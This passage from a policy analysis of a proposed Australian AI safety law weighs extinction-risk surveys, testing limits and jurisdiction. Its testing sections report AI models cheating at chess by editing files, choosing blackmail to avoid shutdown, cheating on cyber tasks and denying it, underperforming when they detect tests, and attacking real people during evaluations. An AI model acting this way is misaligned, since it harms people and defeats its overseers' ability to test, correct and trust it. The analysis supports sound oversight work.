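The best-known numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They gave each participant one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

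| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 5% figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is wrong to report it as a 5% chance of extinction, as people often do. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

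The first and second rows also can't both be right, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. But the group's answer doubled when the question named a particular danger, so part of the 10% probably comes from the wording.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. This is probably the most useful finding for a legislator, because it shows that concern about extreme outcomes was not confined to a few activists, even if the probability estimates were shaky.

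### The forecasting tournament

The 2022 tournament was an attempt to get more careful answers. Its 169 participants worked in teams for several months, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts, about eight times the median of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

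*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. One reason may be how each group came to take part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quotes these figures from the tournament's report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

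The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of extinction risk.

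But the superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they expected slow progress. A follow-up survey asked both groups to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world about as much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Since AI has advanced faster than they expected, the higher figures are probably closer to what the same people would say now.

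### What the newer evidence adds

The Delphi survey of 272 experts, cited earlier in support of the Stress Test's concern about severe outcomes, is much more recent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected the answers between September and November 2025 and reported them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as they were, there was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

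These figures cover any catastrophe that causes at least a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses, not just extinction. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count even if nobody died. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and some had volunteered for the panel. Both factors may have raised the estimates. Forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The panel also overlaps with the Australian campaign. Goldstein took part, and Sadler and Salmon are among the co-authors, many of whom were panellists. A few people can't have changed the results much, but the survey is not fully independent confirmation of the campaigners' views.

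The International AI Safety Report is a better source of common ground. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They take loss of control seriously but caution that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. They make no specific policy recommendations, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes. Campaigners can therefore cite the report to show that loss of control is possible, but not that it is highly likely or that Australia should pass an Act.

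In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote all three in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

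Responses to the warning were divided. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the idea that humanity would go extinct a "hoax" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

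The extinction-risk claim would be a hoax only if the people making it didn't believe it, and there is little sign of that. Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger and Marks may have had money at stake because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but telling investors that nobody knows how to control the product seems unlikely to raise the share price.

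AI safety researchers can be sincere and still be wrong. People who are already frightened of AI are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so the researchers' agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it looks. Their advantage is that they see models before the public does, but they did not publish what they had seen. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore the warnings, but also called them "impossible to validate or appraise". That is a reasonable argument for a transparency duty, because if researchers inside a company have evidence of danger, somebody outside should be able to examine it.

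### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Every estimate of extinction risk from AI is a judgement, because there are no past cases to count, and small changes in how researchers ask the question can change the answer a lot. In research cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

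Estimates also depend on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and its median was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical, and those who know the arguments best are often the ones who found them convincing. But surveying ordinary AI researchers has a problem too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

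Lists of famous people's estimates are even weaker evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20% and Dan Hendrycks's as more than 80%, but notes that many experts don't specify a period and that they mean different things by "doom". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

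Better surveys would use a random sample, a fixed date and a definition that separates death from disempowerment. They would also ask the same question of different groups, with one answering as a percentage and another as odds, to see how much the format changes the answers. Forecasting panels have begun asking about particular scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI killing more than 10% of people. For many of the panel's questions, participants consider different rates of AI progress.

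It would help most to have near-term events on which worried and unworried people make different predictions. The 2022 tournament produced few of these, because people who disagreed sharply about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. Direct evidence about models would be better than any poll. The case for a high probability of extinction would become stronger if increasingly capable systems regularly tried to avoid shutdown in realistic conditions, and weaker if developers could reliably train that behaviour out.

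The evidence doesn't yet support any particular percentage, but a figure of practically zero is hard to defend, since even the more sceptical group in the tournament put the risk at about 1 in 260.

### What an Australian law might be worth: an illustration

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and an Australian law removes one ten-thousandth of that risk. Each person's chance of dying this way falls by one in a million. Among 28 million Australians, that saves an expected 28 lives.

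The government's official figure for converting this into money is A$5.9 million per statistical life in 2025 dollars, from the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026). This is what society is willing to pay for many small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one life saved. Multiplying it by 28 gives about A$165 million, or A$5.90 for each Australian. That is more than five times the AISI's four-year budget, although the law would also impose costs on companies.

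The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | A$165 million |
| Risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure | 11 | A$63 million |
| Risk is 3%, the tournament experts' figure | 84 | A$496 million |
| Risk is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range | 280 | A$1.65 billion |
| Law removes one millionth of the risk | 0.28 | A$1.7 million |
| Law removes one hundredth of the risk | 2,800 | A$16.5 billion |
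| Law removes none of the risk | 0 | Nothing |
| A life is worth half as much again | 28 | A$248 million |
| Extinction would come in 25 years | 28 | A$30 million |

The last row discounts the benefit by 7% a year, the rate in the Office of Impact Analysis' worked example. The office tells officials to test their results by varying the costs and the number of lives saved, but not the value of a life. That is good advice here, because changing the value of a life makes little difference to the result.

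The result depends mainly on what share of the risk the law removes. The superforecasters' and Hubinger's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 26, but the share removed could plausibly be anything from zero to 1%, and no survey has measured it. It could even be negative, for example if the law slowed careful developers and left careless ones alone.

Whether the extinction risk is 0.38% or 3% matters less than it seems. A law costing A$1 billion in total would be worth having if it removed about one part in 1,650 of a 1% risk, or one part in 630 of a 0.38% risk. In either case, whether the law would be good value depends on whether it would work.

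The Delphi survey helps a little with the missing number. Its experts thought "pragmatic" efforts by governments and organisations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a reduction of 44%. If those efforts cut extinction risk by the same proportion, Australia's law would have to contribute about 1/4,400 of the reduction to remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. That doesn't sound absurd for a rich country with a competent evaluator. But the survey didn't specify which measures it meant or ask whether they would work.

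*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination between all the relevant companies and governments. If so, a national testing law would remove almost none of the risk by itself, and any benefit would have to come from helping to bring about such an agreement. The law would reduce the risk more if Australian evaluators found a fault that everyone else had missed and the developer fixed it for all its customers, and less if they only repeated American or British tests.

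Another reason not to base a bill on this calculation is that when everybody's lives are at stake, almost any guess above zero justifies spending a large sum. Someone could produce an equally large figure for the opposite policy by guessing that it removes a slightly larger share of the risk. The calculation is useful for finding out which assumption matters, but it can't establish what that assumption should be.

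### Which duties need the extinction premise

Leaving extinction out makes the law's expected benefits much smaller. If there were instead a 20% chance of an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people worldwide, Australia's proportional share would be about 3,400 deaths, or 680 when multiplied by the 20% chance. Preventing those 680 expected deaths would be worth about A$4 billion. A law that cost A$100 million would have to remove a fortieth of this risk to pay for itself, compared with one part in 16,500 of a 1% extinction risk. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out damage to property and services. Without the extinction premise, a duty therefore needs to be fairly cheap or fairly effective to be worthwhile.

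Several of the proposed duties can be defended without the extinction-risk claim. Incident reporting is probably the easiest, since the government needed to know about the Medicare breach even though it killed no one.

| Duty | Do fraud, cyberattack or biological misuse justify it? | What concern about extinction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Yes, mainly cyberattack | Reports of misbehaviour that has not yet harmed anyone |
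| Disclose a safety framework | Yes | Plans for a system that resists control |
| Independent evaluation before release | Yes, for hacking and biological weapons | Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Security controls during training | Yes | Stricter limits on models that never leave the company |
| Licence to release a model | Possibly, if it could help cause a pandemic | A stronger reason to refuse |
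| Licence to train a model | Hardly | Most of the case |
| Pause, cap on training or ban on superintelligence | Very unlikely | Nearly all of the case |

Of these harms, fraud is the weakest reason for a law limited to frontier developers, though it is a good reason to regulate how people use AI. A scammer can write convincing messages with an old or free model, so testing the newest models before release won't do much to stop scams. Rules for banks, phone companies and online platforms are more promising.

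The risk of cyberattacks gives the law more support, because the newest models may find weaknesses that older ones can't. It justifies testing a model's hacking ability and controlling what an agent can access during training. The risk of biological misuse is the best reason to test before release, because a penalty after a pandemic would come too late to prevent it.

It is less clear whether the case for deception tests depends on extinction risk. Someone worried about extinction wants to know whether a model hides its abilities or resists correction, since either might be the first sign of losing control of it. But a business that lets an agent handle its accounts also wants to know whether the agent lies, so the risk of ordinary harm can justify these tests too.

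A rule that would stop development is hard to justify without the extinction-risk premise. The Productivity Commission estimates AI's benefits at A$116 billion a year, so a pause that delayed all of them by one year would cost Australia roughly that much. If a 1% extinction risk is valued at A$1.65 trillion, the pause would have to remove about 7% of that risk to be worthwhile. Preventing the A$4 billion of expected harm in the attack example would not justify the cost. A halt only to training new models would cost less, because people could keep using the existing ones, but the gap between A$116 billion and A$4 billion is very large.

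Some supporters of a pause don't rely on extinction risk. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced development. White reports that their concerns include AI exploiting security flaws and stealing sensitive data. These harms are serious, but they are a stronger reason for better security and a power to hold back a particular model than for a halt for every developer.

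Supporters of the Australian duties could therefore drop the extinction argument and keep most of their bill. A critic like Sacks would then find it harder to reject the whole bill by rejecting one claim. But a bill drafted only with fraud and misuse in mind might not cover a model that deceived its developers during training and was never released.

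## What safety testing before release can show

Most of the duties in the November proposal assume that someone can find dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model before they cause harm. None of the 2023 warnings argued for this assumption, and the March letter rather undermined it. Testers have since become fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it won't.

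### How testers examine a model

To find out whether a new model could help somebody shut down an Australian electricity company, evaluators would first describe who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which step is hard enough for AI to make a difference. The model might help a novice a lot but add little to what a skilled hacking group can already do. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks among those it checks before release, along with "model autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act by itself. Evaluators can easily miss a threat that isn't on their list.

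Testers then write tasks that stand in for the threat. A small task might be to find the flaw in a page of code. A more realistic one is a cyber range, a practice network that the model has to break into. Designers often plant a weakness in a range, so a way in is known to exist. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range called Zero Energy, a company network that had gone through a security design review and had no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it. That is good evidence that they could break into some real networks, although a real company may have staff who notice the intruder and cut it off.

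Testers cannot run the equivalent test in biology, because it would mean making a pathogen. They use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or a trial in which some novices get help from the model and others have only the internet. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that someone who has never worked in a laboratory could use that knowledge.

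The next step is to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. They switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, give it the tools an attacker would have, and let it try repeatedly. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will usually look harmless after one try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

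The British institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with them on. Testers have to examine the safeguards separately, by having people try to get around them. Safeguards have improved but remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an addition to the International AI Safety Report.

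A test is easy to score when the task is to fetch a particular file, because the model either gets the file or doesn't. If the task is to give advice on growing a virus, an expert or another AI model has to judge the answer. Using an AI model is cheaper, but it makes mistakes.

Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold, such as solving any one of five ranges within ten attempts. They should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because a company with a launch date has an incentive to decide afterwards that a worrying score is acceptable. The choice of threshold is still partly a guess, because nobody knows how many extra attacks on real companies would follow from a given score.

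### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The electricity example is a capability test, because the evaluators ask the model to attack and help it as much as they can. To learn what a model tends to do, they have to give it an ordinary job with an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does.

In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton gave several examples of this kind of test. In one, researchers set leading models to play a very strong chess engine. A model that was losing hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces, although nobody had suggested cheating. In another test, an agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The agent chose blackmail in 96% of trials.

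Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute gave cyber tasks to five frontier models, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. This is a problem for capability tests too, because a model that cheats may get a score it hasn't earned, and evaluators can't rely on its account of how it got that score.

Results about abilities carry over to new situations better than results about tendencies. A model that can break into one well-defended network can probably break into a similar one, but whether it will try may depend on small details of its instructions. The 96% figure comes from one story that researchers engineered. The rate in ordinary offices could be close to zero, and Charlton said nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world.

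The Medicare breach was mainly a failure to predict what the model would tend to do. OpenAI presumably knew that its model had some hacking ability, but it doesn't seem to have expected the model to use that ability on a government portal while researching medical spending. A law that required only capability tests would not cover how a model tends to use its abilities, which mattered most in that case.

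### What the Australian institute does

Australia's AISI became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its British counterpart has tested frontier models since November 2023.

Charlton called the AISI "a national testing capability" and said it was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In the speech, Charlton did not name the models, say how many staff the AISI had or report any results. The staff Charlton introduced included the general manager, Kate Conroy, whom the government appointed in May, according to the Shepparton News. Paul Salmon, the human factors professor who signed the campaign's letter in March 2025, was about to start as safety science research lead. Other team members have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

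Australia's AI Safety Institute (AISI) can also borrow expertise. It lists as technical partners CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. In May the government signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says Australia and Britain aim to share information on AI capabilities and good testing practice. This should help the AISI avoid some of the British institute's early mistakes. But the expertise will be of limited use if the AISI can't get access to models.

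Much of Australia's public work so far has been on methods. In 2025, before the AISI existed, Australian researchers contributed to an international exercise on testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The organisers were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how particular models scored. In July 2026 the Attorney-General's Department reported that the AISI had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when many agents interact. Charlton compared this with city traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in gridlock. Testing one model by itself would miss such a problem. Charlton also expected results later in 2026 from a CSIRO project on how people can oversee very capable systems.

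It would be unfair to expect many findings from the AISI yet. The British institute's first public analysis of trends drew on two years of tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Low funding may be a more lasting problem. Weatherall put the budget of Singapore's institute at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years, compared with about A$7.5 million a year for the AISI. Kate Chaney (2026) calculated that the AISI gets less than one-fifteenth of the British institute's annual funding.

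With that budget, the AISI can't examine every important model in depth. It would probably do more good by repeating a few tests whose results look surprising, or by testing agents on copies of Australian government systems, which foreign institutes have little reason to do.

### Access by agreement and access by law

The government's best-known agreement with a developer is the one Ayres and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed on 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the AISI to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The memorandum does not mention testing or pre-release access to models. It is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements.

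Anthropic (2026) described the agreement more generously, saying it would share findings about its models and take part in joint evaluations. It compared this to its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Anthropic may well do this, but if it sent the AISI a new model two days before release, or not at all, the government could object but could not force it to do otherwise.

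Chaney welcomed the agreement but complained that it was "largely concerned with existential risks", such as loss of control and biological weapons. That description does not fit the text, which mentions neither and has far more about productivity, energy, data centres and start-ups than about safety.

Voluntary testing can still give evaluators extensive access. Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models, yet its institute tested OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards off. A cooperative developer can also help evaluators get the best performance out of a model. That help is difficult to compel, because an engineer who must hand over a model can do so without mentioning which settings make it work well.

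A voluntary agreement covers only companies that sign, and only for as long as they find it convenient. The developer that most needs outside testing may be the least likely to invite it. A statute could cover every frontier developer and state when evaluators get the model, how long they have it, whether they get a version without safeguards, and what they may publish. The evaluation duty that Xinhua reported in November does not specify those details.

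### What 300 clean runs prove

Even with perfect access, evaluators can run a test only a limited number of times. Suppose they give an agent 300 office jobs and it never does anything forbidden. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of it completing all 300 without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A rate much above 1% would make the clean result very unlikely, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

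The test can't distinguish a true failure rate of zero from one of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar jobs. When every run is clean, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million jobs |
|---|---|---|
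| 30 | About 10% | About 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | About 10 |

How low the rate needs to be depends on the harm. One rude email in 100 jobs is a nuisance, but an agent that broke into a computer system once in 100,000 jobs would break into ten a day if it did a million jobs daily. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than that, evaluators need about 300,000 runs without a break-in. If each run cost A$10, that would be A$3 million, a large part of the AISI's annual budget, to check one behaviour in one kind of work. A single break-in during testing would raise the number of runs needed to about 474,000.

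The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluators wrote only ten scenarios and ran each 30 times, and the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, they would have only ten independent results. Ten results without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the test jobs resemble real ones. This is hardest to ensure when somebody is trying to make the model fail. If one odd phrase gets past a safeguard every time, the average failure rate on ordinary requests is no guide to how often the safeguard will fail, because people will share the phrase. Good evaluators therefore search for cases that cause failures instead of sampling typical jobs. Three hundred clean runs on cases chosen to provoke bad behaviour are more reassuring than 300 clean runs on routine ones, but nobody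 can turn them into a failure rate for everyday use without knowing how often such cases arise.

None of this arithmetic is needed when a test finds something. One break-in proves that the model can do it.

### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Charlton, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, said that frontier models were showing "early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness". Situational awareness includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Weatherall wrote that in some experiments AI had detected tests and underperformed in them. Neither said how often this happens, so evaluators can't simply adjust their scores for it.

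Even if a model recognised only some tests as tests, evaluators would be much less likely to see it fail. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but otherwise fails 1% of the time. Only about 30 of 300 runs would show its normal behaviour, and the chance that evaluators see at least one failure would drop from 95% to 26%.

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. An AI model could behave differently in tests without its developer planning it, because the model may learn to distinguish tests from real work during training.

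Evaluators can build tests from real past jobs, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also briefly retrain the model on a task to see whether it has been hiding an ability, or study its internal activity as it works. The last two methods require much deeper access than a public version of the model provides, so whether evaluators can use them will depend partly on how much access the law guarantees.

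### Disagreement over scores

Two competent evaluators can also get different results from the same model. One may give the model more attempts, better tools or clearer instructions. They may even disagree about what happened in a given run.

The AI Security Institute has published results from a 2025 international exercise in which human evaluators and AI judges both assessed whether agents had behaved safely. The AI verdicts differed from the human ones about 23% of the time for one judge model and 28% for another. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Newer models are probably better judges. The exercise compared ways of scoring, whereas a comparison of whole institutes would also include all the other differences between them.

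Suppose a law allows an agent to fail in no more than 2% of runs. Human evaluators watch 1,000 runs and count 24 failures, so the agent fails the test. An AI judge that misses a quarter of those failures counts 18, and the agent passes. A developer free to choose its own evaluator would therefore have a reason to choose the AI judge. If a score has legal consequences, the regulator will have to set the scoring method as well as the threshold.

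### Harm during the tests

The Medicare breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

Outside evaluators have had the same trouble. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In one case, a model without safety filters tried to trick a programmer, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews). The institute is one of the most experienced in the world, so a new one in Canberra could have the same problem.

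Capability testing is risky because evaluators remove the safeguards and encourage the model to attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published two days after Albanese announced the new duties, advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, give it passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. The guidance is voluntary. If Parliament requires more testing, it should probably make similar precautions compulsory for the AISI and private evaluators as well as for developers.

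### What disclosure adds

Disclosing how a test was run lets other people see how weak it was, though it doesn't improve the test. A developer that says its model passed a cyber evaluation may have given the model 300 attempts with good tools and no safeguards, or five attempts with the safeguards on. OpenAI's entry in the OECD pilot describes the kinds of risk the company examines, but an Australian hospital couldn't use a list of risks to judge whether a particular model was fit to handle its network.

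A useful report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested and whether its safeguards were on. It would list the tools used, the number of attempts and every failure, and state who scored the runs and what the company decided as a result. Some details should go only to the regulator, because publishing a full account of how a model helped design a toxin would be dangerous.

There is little evidence on whether developers keep to the safety frameworks they publish. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 12 companies published frameworks in 2025, but implementation can be mixed and outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify. This finding supports Good Ancestors' case for a legal duty. Good Ancestors contributed to the international report behind it, but was only one contributor to a very large project. The finding is also unsurprising. If a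 company promises to test a model again after every major improvement, for example, outsiders can't tell whether it did unless they know when the improvements happened.

The evidence doesn't show that frameworks make companies behave better. It does suggest that publishing one isn't enough, and that a law should also require records of how the company applied it. A company that falsely told Australian customers it followed a framework might be liable for misleading conduct under the Australian Consumer Law, but a customer would struggle to prove it without those records. Several foreign laws already require some disclosure, so the main developers would have part of the paperwork ready.

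A duty to disclose results could also discourage rigorous testing. If a company must report whatever it finds but doesn't have to look for anything, the simplest way to keep a clean record is to run easy tests. This is a good reason to combine a duty to report with a duty to test, and to let the AISI repeat some of the tests without warning.

### Which duties the evidence supports

Test results can't justify a law that treats any model scoring above a general pass mark as safe. Evaluators can't rule out rare failures with a few hundred runs, can't be sure that the model didn't recognise that it was being tested, and don't always agree on the score. A pass mark could also do harm if customers took a certificate as proof of safety, or if courts accepted it as a complete defence.

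A fail mark is much easier to defend than a pass mark, because a test result showing that a model can carry out an attack is far more reliable than one suggesting that it can't. Parliament could require that if a model without safeguards completes a specified attack, its developer may not release it until skilled people have spent, say, a month trying and failing to get around the safeguards. Choosing the attack is difficult because evaluators can measure a model's ability, but someone else has to decide how much of that ability the public should have. If the fail mark had been solving Zero Energy, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed. Some people would approve of that, while others would point out that companies could use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

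The case for a duty to test and report is strong. It requires only that testing find some dangers that people would otherwise discover later, even if testing can't prove a model safe. The duty should apply from training onwards and cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

The case for monitoring models after release is at least as strong, because rare failures show up only when a model does a great deal of work. Three hundred tests before release would have a 0.3% chance of catching the agent that breaks into a system once in 100,000 jobs. If that agent then did a million jobs a day, a monitor that noticed only half of its break-ins would find about five on the first day. Monitoring has drawbacks, including a loss of privacy, because a person or program has to look at what customers' agents are doing. It also finds failures only after they happen, so it can't replace pre-release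 tests for biological misuse, even though those tests are imperfect.

Open-weight models need stricter tests before release, because the developer can't monitor the copies afterwards. These models should be judged on their test results with the safeguards off.

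## Whether Australian law can bind developers based abroad

Nearly all the developers that the proposed Australian law would cover are foreign. Parliament can impose testing or reporting duties on them without much difficulty, but getting them to comply is harder. Their compliance depends on how much they earn in Australia and whether complying would delay their business elsewhere.

### Constitutional power

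Section 51(xx) of the Constitution lets the federal parliament make laws about "foreign corporations", along with trading and financial corporations formed in Australia. In the Work Choices case of 2006, the High Court read this power broadly and upheld a national system of employment law that relied mainly on it. On that reading, Parliament can very probably also regulate how a company tests its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American corporations, so Parliament doesn't need a treaty to regulate them.

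Training a model overseas, for example in Texas, also does little to put its developer beyond Parliament's power to legislate. In 1991 the High Court upheld an Act that let Australia prosecute people for war crimes committed in Europe during the Second World War. Most of the judges accepted that Parliament's power over external affairs extends to events outside Australia, even without a treaty.

The corporations power doesn't cover individuals or loose groups of volunteers who modify and publish a model. Parliament could probably regulate them under its power over communications services, but a bill that defined a developer as a corporation would not cover them.

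### How an Act applies overseas

Australian courts assume that an Act applies only within Australia unless Parliament indicates otherwise, so the drafters of an AI law would have to specify which foreign companies and conduct it covers. A common test is whether the company carries on business in Australia. The competition regulator relied on this test when it sued Valve, the American company behind the Steam games store, for telling customers they had no right to refunds. Valve argued that the law of Washington State governed its contracts. The Federal Court held in 2016 that Valve carried on business in Australia, where it had about two million customer accounts, and fined it A$3 million.

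OpenAI would easily meet that test because it sells subscriptions to Australians. If Parliament applied the duties to all of a company's models, they could then cover even those it had never sold, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

The law would need a different jurisdictional test to cover a developer with no Australian customers. Federal hacking offences can already apply to someone overseas if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia. Parliament could write a reporting duty on the same basis, which would cover any developer whose AI agent accessed an Australian computer without permission.

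### Companies with few local assets

A legal ruling against a foreign company doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In 2021 the Australian Information Commissioner ordered Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, to stop collecting images of Australians and delete those it had. A tribunal agreed in 2023 that Australian privacy law applied to Clearview. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner stopped pursuing the company, without announcing that Clearview had deleted any images. Clearview had little Australian business to lose, because it was no longer selling to Australian police.

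American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines, so an Australian regulator has to find something inside Australia to act on, such as a local subsidiary or money Australian customers owe the developer. Parliament could also let the regulator order app stores to remove a product, order internet providers to block a website, or forbid Australian businesses to use a model. These orders would hurt Australian users too, so a sensible regulator would save them for serious breaches. Some users would get around a block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

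The European Union's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A similar Australian rule would at least give the regulator someone to serve with documents. Good Ancestors' proposal to keep secretive developers out of critical infrastructure might work better, because the regulator would only need the cooperation of Australian energy and water companies, which can't move overseas.

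### What happened when Australia regulated foreign platforms

In February 2021 Parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, which would let the government force Google and Facebook into arbitration over payments to news publishers. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine. On 18 February Facebook blocked news for Australian users, and also took down pages belonging to health departments, emergency services and charities. Five days later it agreed to restore news after the government promised amendments. One of these required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it.

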